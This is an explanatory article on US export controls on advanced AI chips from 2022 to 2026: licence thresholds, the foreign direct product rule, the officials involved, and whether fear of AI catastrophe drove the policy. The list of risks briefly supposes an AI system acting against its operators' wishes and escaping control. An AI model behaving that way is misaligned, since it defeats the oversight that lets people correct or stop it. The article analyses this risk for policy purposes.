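# US export controls on advanced AI chips as a response to AI risk

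## AI chips, export licences and the risks in dispute

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has revised the restrictions every year since. In November 2026 it extended them to computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres in other countries. Officials defended the rules mainly on military and competitive grounds, but some of the people behind the rules also worried about catastrophic risk. This is the chance that AI contributes to mass death or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse, accident, war or systems that escape control.

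Few measures motivated even partly by worry about AI risk have had as much legal force as the export controls on advanced chips. Chips are countable objects that only a few companies know how to make, so governments can regulate them far more easily than code or ideas. But it isn't obvious that a rule adopted to beat a rival can also make AI safer. Export controls restrict foreign buyers, while American companies, which have built most of the strongest AI systems, can still buy as many chips as they can pay for. Any safety benefit must therefore be indirect, and depends on how a smaller Chinese chip supply affects the behaviour of developers and governments on both sides.

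### Why AI needs so many chips, and who makes them

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a huge collection of learned numbers called weights. Developers train it by feeding it text, measuring how badly it predicts what comes next, adjusting every weight slightly, and repeating. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these operations at a time, while an AI chip does many thousands. People in the field call this processing power "compute".

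Some rough arithmetic gives the scale. Take a training run of $10^{26}$ operations, about the size of the largest runs of the mid-2020s. Nvidia's H100, the company's leading data-centre chip of 2022, can do about $10^{15}$ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and developers do well to get 40 per cent of that in practice. A single chip would then need

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 2.5 \times 10^{11} \text{ seconds},$$

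which is about 7,900 years. Thirty thousand of them, wired together so that they work as one machine, need a little over three months.

Running the finished model also takes many chips. One answer requires very little computation compared with training, but millions of people ask at once. Memory is often the bottleneck, because the chip has to read the weights repeatedly as it produces its output, and it sits idle when they arrive late. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack beside the processor, shortens that wait.

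Only a few companies supply these chips and the memory and machines needed to make them. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the open market, and AMD is a distant second. Google and Amazon design their own, largely for their own data centres. Neither Nvidia nor AMD owns a factory that could make its best chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them, and it prints their finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the supply of HBM. A country that loses access to one of these steps has hardly any other supplier and must learn to do the step itself, as China is trying to do with Huawei's Ascend chips.

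For a regulator in Washington the awkward part is that so many of these companies are foreign.

### How a licence requirement works

BIS issues the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations restrict exports based on the item, who receives it, or how they will use it. The Commerce Control List covers the item-based controls by giving each item a code, which together with the destination determines whether the seller needs a licence. Advanced AI chips above certain performance thresholds are coded 3A090, and computers that contain them are coded 4A090.

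For a long time, this system barely covered transactions in which nothing was shipped or transferred. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the regulations, since the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats the November 2026 rule as a significant exception to that advice and an apparent expansion of the authority BIS claims under the 2018 act.

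A licence requirement also falls short of a ban, because BIS can approve applications, and its review policy can differ for the same chip. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) reports that under the October 2023 rules, applications to ship a controlled chip to China faced a presumption of denial, while applications to ship it to Saudi Arabia had a presumption of approval if the buyer had no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

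The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change the chance of getting an export licence without changing the list of chips that need one. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, though they still needed a licence. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) include independent laboratory testing of every shipment and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume of that product sold for use in the United States.

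The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send specified items without a licence. Licence applications usually face a presumption of denial. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the list is decided by a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury. By July 2024 it held roughly 715 Chinese entities.

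### One shipment, from Taiwan to Singapore

Suppose that in December 2026 Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, orders a rack of Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia designed the chips in California, but TSMC made them in Taiwan, a server company there built them into a rack, and the rack ships directly to Singapore. Why should American law apply to goods that never enter the United States?

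The foreign direct product rule covers foreign-made goods, even those with no American parts, when they are the direct product of American software or technology, or of a factory whose essential equipment is American. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains "direct product" as the immediate result of using that technology. An Nvidia chip qualifies because American engineers designed it with American software and TSMC's factories depend on American tools. A covered chip stays under US jurisdiction even inside a foreign-made board or server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

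So the rack is subject to US rules, and the next step is to find out whether this buyer needs a licence. Before 19 November 2026 a Singaporean buyer with no Chinese parent could usually do without one. Since that date Singapore has been among the destinations that require a licence for such chips, with case-by-case review and an exemption for companies with American headquarters. A few days later BIS put Megaspeed itself on the Entity List, which turned case-by-case review into a presumption of denial. (BIS cited a "significant risk" that the listed companies would divert chips. It did not claim that any of them had done so.)

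Specialists disagree about how much that last step achieved. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a tag that applies a broader foreign direct product rule to named companies. Without it, he argued, the listing would do essentially nothing about chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, which reports his objection, counters that a separate foreign direct product rule for advanced computing already covers the top Nvidia and AMD chips wherever they come from. The National Law Review analysis confirms that BIS kept that rule in place worldwide. McGuire therefore seems to be wrong about the best chips, but he may well be right about weaker ones that fall below the control list's thresholds.

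The rule works abroad mainly because a company that defies it risks losing the American tools, software and customers it depends on. The rule does not place American inspectors in Taiwanese factories.

### Three aims that people run together

Defenders of the controls often cite several purposes together, but these purposes imply different answers about who should be denied which chips.

The military aim of the controls is to keep advanced chips from China's armed forces. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the chips' use in weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and in faster military planning. In a 2024 announcement BIS again described advanced chips as "critical for military advantage". This aim is hard to meet because a laboratory that trains software to recognise targets may need only a few thousand chips. A policy that halves a country's total supply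 can leave such a laboratory fully equipped.

If the aim is instead to keep an economic lead, the total does matter. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a legal briefing, identifies continued American leadership in AI as the primary concern of the October 2023 revision. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) likewise describes the ban on the most advanced chips as a way to keep an edge over China. Someone with this aim has to count Nvidia's lost sales as a cost, and can even argue for selling China second-best chips so that its developers stay dependent on American suppliers.

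The third aim, preventing catastrophe, applies regardless of nationality. A reckless laboratory in California is as worrying as one in Hangzhou, but an export control does nothing about the Californian one. The measure closest to this aim was probably a control on model weights in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025. It covered the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private. But BIS justified even this control on national security and foreign policy grounds, never enforced it, and deleted it in November 2026.

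The November 2026 rule's use of "super intelligence" can mislead newcomers. The phrase is the administration's term for AI, as VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* points out. The same rule applies the abbreviation "SI" to software that recommends products to shoppers.

Chinese companies may keep renting large amounts of advanced computing power abroad if they use it exclusively for commercial recommendation systems and BIS receives the required report, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Because these systems earn a great deal of money, the exemption fits a concern about weapons or the most capable general-purpose models much better than a goal of holding back China's technology companies in general.

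### Four routes to catastrophe

Chip controls could push each of the main dangers in either direction.

- Misuse means that a person or government uses AI to do mass harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. Controls could lower this risk by leaving fewer developers able to train such a model, or raise it if developers short of chips compete by publishing their weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them.
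- Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Controls could help by keeping the number of developers at the frontier small enough to supervise, but they make things worse if the leading companies treat a safe lead as a licence to build faster.
- War between the United States and China could become deadlier with AI weapons, which controls may delay. They could also make war likelier, since a China that cannot buy TSMC's best chips has less to lose if fighting over Taiwan destroys the factories.
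- Developers under competitive pressure may skimp on safety work. A comfortable lead could give the front-runner months for testing that it would otherwise skip, while a policy that presents AI as a contest makes every such month look like a gift to the other side, and may drive the follower to cut corners to catch up.

Several of these possibilities rest on guesses about how companies and governments respond to scarcity. The weight each possibility deserves depends a good deal on what the rules restricted and when.

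### The measures, October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and restricts the help that Americans may give to advanced Chinese chip factories.
- 17 October 2023: BIS revises the chip thresholds and extends the licence requirement to more than 40 countries and territories. A companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covers more chipmaking tools.
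- April 2024: BIS corrects and clarifies both of the October 2023 rules.
- 2 December 2024: BIS adds 140 organisations to the Entity List. It also restricts HBM and widens its reach over foreign-made chipmaking equipment, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
- 13 January 2025: BIS releases the AI diffusion rule, with a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, tiers of countries and the control on model weights.
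- 16 January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out further checks for chip factories and packaging companies.
- April 2025: The government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell China the H20, a chip built to fit under the earlier limits. It relents in July.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI diffusion rule, two days before companies would have had to comply, and leaves the older chip controls in place, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains.
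- September 2025: BIS extends Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries in which listed companies hold at least half the shares. It suspends the change in November 2025 after talks with China, and a year later prolongs the suspension to January 2027.
- 15 January 2026: BIS begins case-by-case review of some chip exports to China and Macau.
- 16 November 2026: BIS releases the remote-access rule, in force from 19 November. Suppliers need a licence to equip any data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exemptions, and formally repeals the AI diffusion rule.
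- 23 November 2026: BIS files the rule that puts Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List.

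## How concern about advanced AI reached the officials who wrote the rules

President Biden's staff worked on chip controls for nearly two years before BIS published the October 2022 rule, and several of them had studied advanced AI before entering government. One had researched threats to human survival at Oxford. A foundation concerned with global catastrophes had funded the think tank where some of them had worked. The officials' own statements are much weaker evidence than their career histories that worry about AI itself produced the controls.

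"Worry about AI" can refer to two different fears. One official may fear that China will build very powerful AI before the United States does and use it to win wars or dictate terms to everyone else. Another may fear what such a system would do whoever controls it, even the United States.

### From research institutes into the White House

The idea of using chips as a chokepoint is older than the Biden administration. The first Trump administration took this approach against Huawei, according to The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy that interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but this had little effect because suppliers reasoned that goods shipped from outside the United States weren't American exports. In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from selling chips made in Taiwan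 to Huawei. It also pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's best machines out of China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in an interview with the magazine, *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), that the Trump administration had pioneered the kind of restriction his own team took further.

Meanwhile, two institutions outside the executive branch were working out how else the chokepoint could be used. One was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to study how AI could strengthen national security. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Chris McGuire led its research. McGuire recalls the staff realising that the chokepoint existed and that Trump's officials had shown which legal tools would work on it. The commission's 2021 report recommended export controls on China.

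The commission also called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. People who were mainly worried about the technology itself would probably not have asked for so much more of it in the armed forces.

The other institution was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Jason Matheny, who led it, had also worked for the commission, and before that had researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan co-authored CSET reports that urged the United States and its allies to tighten their control over chips and the machines that make them. Gregory Allen, of the Center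 for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), considers CSET and the commission the two most influential outside bodies on chip controls.

By 2021 Matheny, Chhabra, Buchanan, Khan and McGuire had all taken posts at the National Security Council or the White House science office. According to Transformer's summary, WIRED's 2025 article *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* traces the key work to people who overlapped at CSET and the science office, including Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the controls and secured the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments.

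Their first instructions, from the presidential transition, concerned chipmaking equipment, and the plan was later extended to AI chips. The first Trump administration had already targeted Chinese chipmaking, so a White House without any of these people might well have restricted equipment anyway. They probably added the controls aimed at AI.

Part of the money behind this network came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and focused on global catastrophic risk. It funded CSET and the RAND Corporation, a defence research organisation. It also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. It had earlier given OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

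Transformer, the main source for this funding history, has a stake in it because its primary funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. Transformer discloses these ties, and the article is hardly flattering to the foundation, since the author places its grantees among the groups that persuaded Washington of a race she considers overstated. The article makes at least one mistake, listing model weights among the items BIS restricted in October 2022, although BIS first controlled them in January 2025.

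The grants are weak evidence of a motive. A donor worried about catastrophe paid for an institute where people were developing chip policy, but the grants don't show that the donor asked for chip controls or that the scholars shared its worry. Matheny's time at Oxford is the clearest personal link between research on human survival and the team that wrote the controls, but it involves only one person.

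### Sullivan's case for the largest possible lead

Sullivan laid out the thinking behind the controls on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule. He was speaking at an event hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the think tank Schmidt founded to continue the commission's work. Four days earlier, SCSP had warned in *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases First Report* (2022) that the United States could lose a technology competition with China.

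American policy had long followed what Sullivan called a "sliding scale". The government tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, so the limit on what a rival could buy rose as the technology improved. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said this approach was out of date and that the country must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

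A toy example shows how much this changes. Suppose each generation of chips is twice as fast as the last, and a rival may buy chips two generations old. Under a sliding scale, its best legal chip is always a quarter as fast as the best American one. Now freeze the limit at today's level. After $n$ more generations the ratio is

$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n+2}},$$

which is a sixteenth after two generations and a sixty-fourth after four. The rival is no worse off in absolute terms, but the gap keeps growing without anyone tightening the rule. (All of this assumes that the rival can't make, smuggle or rent anything better, which is a lot to assume.)

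Sullivan justified the change mostly by describing a competitor determined to overtake the United States and ready to spend almost without limit. He also argued that export controls could harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces, citing that year's restrictions on Russia, which he said had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. The Russian example wasn't quite independent evidence for the China policy. Two people told The Wire China that at a Christmas party in 2021 Sullivan had asked why the government wouldn't do to Russia what it was already planning to do to China.

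Sullivan said little about AI in the speech. He listed it with microelectronics and quantum systems among the computing technologies that would matter over the coming decade, and did not mention AI systems escaping control or helping someone build a pathogen. In the 2026 interview with The Wire China, he gave AI a far larger role, saying that even before ChatGPT his team had "conviction" that AI would transform basically everything and that compute was central to it. Officials often remember themselves as more far-sighted than they were, but the CSET reports, the commission's work and a public remark by Chhabra all predate the rule.

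### The reasons officials gave in 2022

One week before the rule came out, Chhabra took questions at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The Commerce Department had just sent Nvidia letters requiring licences for its best chips, and the moderator asked whether more was coming. According to the transcript of Brookings' *Global China* (2022), Chhabra answered that the letters covered only the most advanced AI chips, which the government had identified by their computing power and by how fast they exchange data when linked in large numbers. He said the concern was what some countries might do with such chips in modelling and with large language models, "but obviously, weapons development as well".

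Large language models are the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two months later. Chhabra's remark is therefore good evidence that at least one architect of the policy was thinking about more than missiles. But the remark was about what foreign countries might do with AI, and he connected it to keeping America's technological lead. The attention to linked chips doesn't show which use worried him most, since simulating a nuclear weapon and training a language model both take a large cluster.

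Some of the pressure to act had little to do with any theory of AI. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, and officials wanted them in place before Chinese companies could buy the H100. In August, the Chinese military held large exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited the island. A former official told The Wire China that the exercises made steps already under way more urgent but weren't the reason for the controls.

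When BIS announced the rule, it cited military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses as its reasons. Analysts noticed at once that AI was involved in all three. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* treated the rule as a new policy on AI as well as on semiconductors. But BIS saw the danger as coming from the Chinese state, which might use AI as a tool for war or repression.

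Officials' stated reasons don't fully reveal their private motives. BIS has to justify its controls on national security or foreign policy grounds, so an official who privately feared runaway AI would still have had to argue in terms of the Chinese military. People with such fears also had a reason to keep quiet. In a talk titled *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, who used to work on AI policy at the Pentagon, recalls that many technologists once thought it dangerous even to talk to Washington about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They called the subject an "info hazard" because officials who understood it might speed up what the technologists feared.

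All this makes it possible that a hidden fear of AI motivated the policy, but it isn't evidence that one did. If silence counted as confirmation, we could attribute any policy to the same fear.

The Verge's 2026 report *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* mentions AGI in its account of a planning exercise that Sullivan convened at the White House in 2022. Agencies worked through how an AI arms race with China might unfold, with possibilities ranging from trade wars to real wars and "possibly even the arrival of AGI". The wording is The Verge's, from more than three years after the event, and "possibly even" leaves open whether the participants planned for AGI or merely listed it. Without a participant's account, it's hard to give the exercise much weight. Even on the most generous reading, the officials considered AGI as one possible development in a contest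 with China.

The record for 2022 therefore suggests that officials strongly believed AI would matter to national power and wanted to keep China from gaining that power with American chips. Some may already have thought of the competition as a race to something like human-level AI. There is almost no evidence that officials restricted chips because they feared what AI would do regardless of who controlled it.

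### Commerce and the White House disagree about the line

Inside the government, people argued mainly about how much trade to give up. Biden told his staff to "use a scalpel" on chips, according to former officials, but to "go for the jugular" in broader economic and technological competition with China. Sullivan's slogan was "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. The slogan left open how many technologies to control, and the White House wanted to control more than the Commerce Department did.

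Officials clashed in 2023, when BIS was revising the first rule. Nvidia had responded to that rule with the A800, a modified version of its A100 chip for the Chinese market. The Commerce Department, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia keep selling a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, according to one of The Wire China's sources. The White House and the three other departments involved refused, and the revised rule banned the A800.

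Raimondo took a hard line on the rest of the policy. She favoured extending the controls to more countries, and a person familiar with the negotiations recalls her threatening allies who wouldn't adopt similar limits. But in December 2024, shortly before she left office as head of the department that enforces the controls, she said publicly that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand".

The White House's position in the quarrel over the A800 fits a belief that the total supply of compute decides who leads in AI, since a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. This is some evidence that AI, and not only weapons, was driving the policy by 2023, but it is not evidence either way about whether any of the officials involved thought AI was dangerous in itself.

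### After ChatGPT

According to Sullivan, the arrival of language models changed the scope of the controls but not their purpose. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, a podcast interview from mid-2025, he said the controls were originally meant to deny a serious competitor an input for its military and intelligence advantage. Language models made his team reconsider "what exactly is inside the yard", but the goal was still a national security advantage over China. This change of mind seems slightly at odds with the conviction about AI that he recalled in the 2026 interview. Both accounts could be true if his team always expected AI to be important and only later came to think that general-purpose models might be the most important part of it.

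According to Transformer, key members of the administration grew increasingly concerned with AGI after ChatGPT's release, and three ideas spread through Washington. "Short timelines" meant that AGI might arrive within a few years, "fast takeoff" meant that progress would then be sudden, and "decisive strategic advantage" meant that whoever reached AGI first would dominate permanently.

Short timelines, fast takeoff and decisive advantage together make a much stronger case for chip controls than any one of them does alone. China will presumably learn to make good chips eventually, so controls that delay it by a few years are most useful if advanced AI arrives in those years. A fast takeoff would turn a lead of months into an enormous gap in capability, and a decisive advantage would make that gap permanent. If timelines are longer, China has time to build its own chip industry, and without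 a fast takeoff or decisive advantage it can catch up later, as it has in many other technologies.

The political scientist Henry Farrell saw the same reasoning behind the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. On his blog, Programmable Mutter, he described the rule as a set of bets, including that more compute makes better AI and that AGI is close. He quoted an unnamed official who had told the *Financial Times* that American models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, "and so every minute counts". Farrell, who doubted that AGI was close, inferred from remarks like this one that officials believed it was. The inference seems fair, since an official who expected the contest to last decades would have little reason to say that every minute counts.

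By the end of Biden's term, officials did speak publicly of catastrophe. Three days before leaving office, Sullivan called the news site Axios to give a warning. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrased him as saying that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed in the arms race. Because the paraphrase puts both fears in one sentence, it is hard to tell how much weight Sullivan gave to each.

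In a podcast interview a few months later, Sullivan sorted AI's effects into security, economics, society and existential questions. The security risks he listed included terrorists or criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which would be dangerous whichever country built the model. He called the existential questions, such as machines turning on humanity, "too imponderable at the moment". When the host, Nathan Labenz, pressed him, Sullivan said that he took them seriously but felt less equipped to answer them, and hoped that work on nearer problems would prepare governments for the larger ones. He had also circulated *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself, and asked technologists how plausible it was.

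Sullivan knew about the fear that AI could be dangerous in anyone's hands and didn't dismiss it, but he didn't use it to justify the controls. Labenz complained that the controls' defenders kept changing the aim, from denying China military uses, to denying it the best models, to merely running ten times as many AI workers as China could. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he wanted the United States to win the race to very powerful AI and that denying China compute would help. When he talked about reducing AI risk together with China, he pointed to a different policy, his administration's dialogue with Beijing on AI risk.

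TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* found a similar ranking among current and former White House insiders, who saw losing America's lead as a bigger danger than AI escaping human control. There is strong evidence that, after ChatGPT, officials feared China would get powerful AI first. Senior officials by then also worried about what AI could do in anyone's hands, but the reasons they gave for keeping the chips from China were nearly always about China.

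## The October 2022 rule and its October 2023 revision

In the October 2022 rule, BIS set numerical thresholds for the two features Chhabra had named a week earlier, computing power and the speed of links between chips. Exporters could check a chip against both thresholds using its data sheet. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering China a chip that fell below one threshold but matched the restricted A100 in nearly every other respect.

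### Two thresholds, and the chips that missed one

On 7 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) released a rule that required a licence to send a chip to China only if the chip met both a speed condition and an interconnect condition.

A chip met the rule's speed threshold if the number of operations it could do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800. Multiplying by the number of bits makes speeds for different kinds of arithmetic comparable, because an AI chip can usually process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In BIS's example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both come to 4,800.

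A chip met the interconnect threshold if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, counting both directions and all its connections. Traffic with "volatile memories", which include high-bandwidth memory, didn't count, so the rule didn't limit how fast a chip's memory could be.

Nvidia's A100, its leading chip of 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is

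$$312 \times 16 = 4{,}992.$$

The A100's NVLink connections, which join the chips inside a server, carry 600 gigabytes a second, and an ordinary connection to the rest of the server adds 64. The A100 met both conditions, so it needed a licence. Its score was only 4 per cent above the threshold, so BIS probably set the threshold with this chip in mind.

To make the A800, Nvidia cut NVLink to 400 gigabytes a second and left the processor's speed alone. The links now added up to 464, and the chip no longer needed a licence despite its score of 4,992. Nvidia later did the same to the H100, which scores about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. The H100's NVLink runs at 900 gigabytes a second. The version for China, the H800, got 400, or 528 with its faster server connection. (DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later trained a famous model on H800s.)

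The H800's slower links slow down training because chips that train a model together have to stop and share results many thousands of times. If each round takes 80 milliseconds of calculation and 20 of communication on H100s, the communication takes 900/400 times as long on H800s, or 45 milliseconds, and the whole round takes 125 milliseconds instead of 100. This slowdown matters, but a buyer can make up for it with a quarter more chips. Good engineers can also reduce the delay by arranging the work so that the chips calculate while they communicate.

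BIS probably included the interconnect condition to protect ordinary trade. A gaming chip can be very fast, but nobody has to wire thousands of them together to play a game, so fast links are a reasonable sign that a chip is meant for big clusters. However, the condition was easy to avoid, because Nvidia could reduce link speed without giving up much that its Chinese customers cared about.

### Supercomputers, chip factories and Americans abroad

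Another part of the 2022 rule did account for how many chips a buyer combined. BIS required a licence for various items, including many chips below the two thresholds, if the seller knew they were going into a supercomputer in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can do 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, which is room for about 400 racks.

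An A800 does up to 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 5,100 of them in one hall would qualify. A Chinese company could therefore, in principle, buy A800s without a licence unless it wanted to put several thousand in one place. But the limit depended on what the seller knew, and a seller may know little about how a customer will arrange its racks.

BIS also tried to stop China from making advanced chips for itself. It put certain deposition tools, which lay down the very thin films of metal inside a chip, on the control list. More broadly, it required a licence for anything under US jurisdiction that a seller knew would help to make chips at an advanced Chinese factory. Covington, an American law firm, lists the factories that counted as advanced:

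- those making logic chips (processors) at the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or below, or with transistors that stand up from the surface of the silicon;
- those making DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or below;
- those making NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more.

A seller who didn't know whether a factory met these criteria still needed a licence for chipmaking equipment and materials. BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial, but considered them case by case for plants in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries.

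Export controls on goods do little if Americans can install and repair the foreign equivalents, so BIS also restricted "US persons". The term covers American companies, citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, and anyone physically in the United States. They now needed a licence to ship or service equipment for an advanced Chinese chip factory, even if the equipment had no American content. BIS relied on its power to stop Americans from supporting weapons of mass destruction. It argued that China mixes its civilian and military industries so thoroughly that an engineer can't tell which chips will end up in a missile programme.

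The 2023 revision clarified that this restriction applied to people who authorise shipments or who deliver or service equipment, but not to clerical staff. One commenter warned that China might pay engineers to give up their American nationality. BIS replied that it "highly discourages" this but had no authority over immigration.

The chip thresholds affected Chinese designers as well as Nvidia. Under a new foreign direct product rule, a Chinese company that had TSMC make a chip it had designed faced the same licence requirement as a company buying one, if the chip was above both thresholds. BIS said military users had previously obtained chips from Chinese designers. It expected the whole 2022 rule to lead to about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, 1,600 of them for advanced chips and the computers that contain them.

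In January 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to Macau in a short rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS reused the main title for its much larger revision in October 2023.

### Why BIS dropped the interconnect test

In the October 2023 revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it had learned that some unrestricted chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones. A BIS summary also cites public comments and recent technical developments as reasons for removing interconnect speed from the test.

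The speed threshold stayed at 4,800. BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is the chip's score divided by the area of its silicon. The A800 and H800 both score above 4,800, so removing the interconnect test was enough to make them require a licence, whatever their density, though officials said the new density threshold would catch them, according to Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication.

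The density threshold addresses a different workaround, in which a company buys many small chips and combines them. If an A100 were cut into three equal chips, each would score 1,664, far below 4,800, but together they would do as much arithmetic as the original. Each would still have the A100's density, because the score and the area shrink together. A density threshold can therefore catch small chips built with technology as good as that in large ones.

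The 2023 controls still have a floor, which is a score of 1,600. If an A100 were divided into four chips, each would score 1,248 and fall below it. BIS presumably accepted this because each extra chip adds wiring, power use and communication delays, and because a much lower floor would have restricted many ordinary products.

BIS also said more about AI models themselves in the 2023 revision. The 2022 rule had mostly presented AI as one of several uses for advanced computing. The revision refers to "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern", which could help design weapons of mass destruction, and lists cyberattacks among the military uses of frontier models. People worried about AI misuse raise similar concerns, though BIS was still focused on the Chinese state.

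### The formulas and the bands

BIS named the revised score total processing performance (TPP). The two measures are

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{applicable die area in mm}^2}.$$

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can do per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Data sheets count that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. A chip with several processing units gets the sum of their scores, and a chip that works at several precisions gets the highest of its scores.

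The 2023 revision defines bit length as the length of the numbers being multiplied. The 2022 text used the largest input or output, so a literal reading could double the score of the many AI chips that multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total at 32 bits. Exporters must use the figure for "dense" calculations. Nvidia often advertises a figure twice as high, which a chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in the data.

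The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors.

The bands for data-centre chips were as follows.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | Chips bound for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any | Licence, presumption of denial |
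| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 | Notify BIS first |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 | Notify BIS first |

The density threshold of 5.92 is roughly the density of a nearly full-sized die that just reaches the old performance threshold of 4,800. Dividing 4,800 by 5.92 gives an area of about 811 square millimetres, and the largest die that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure is about 858 square millimetres.

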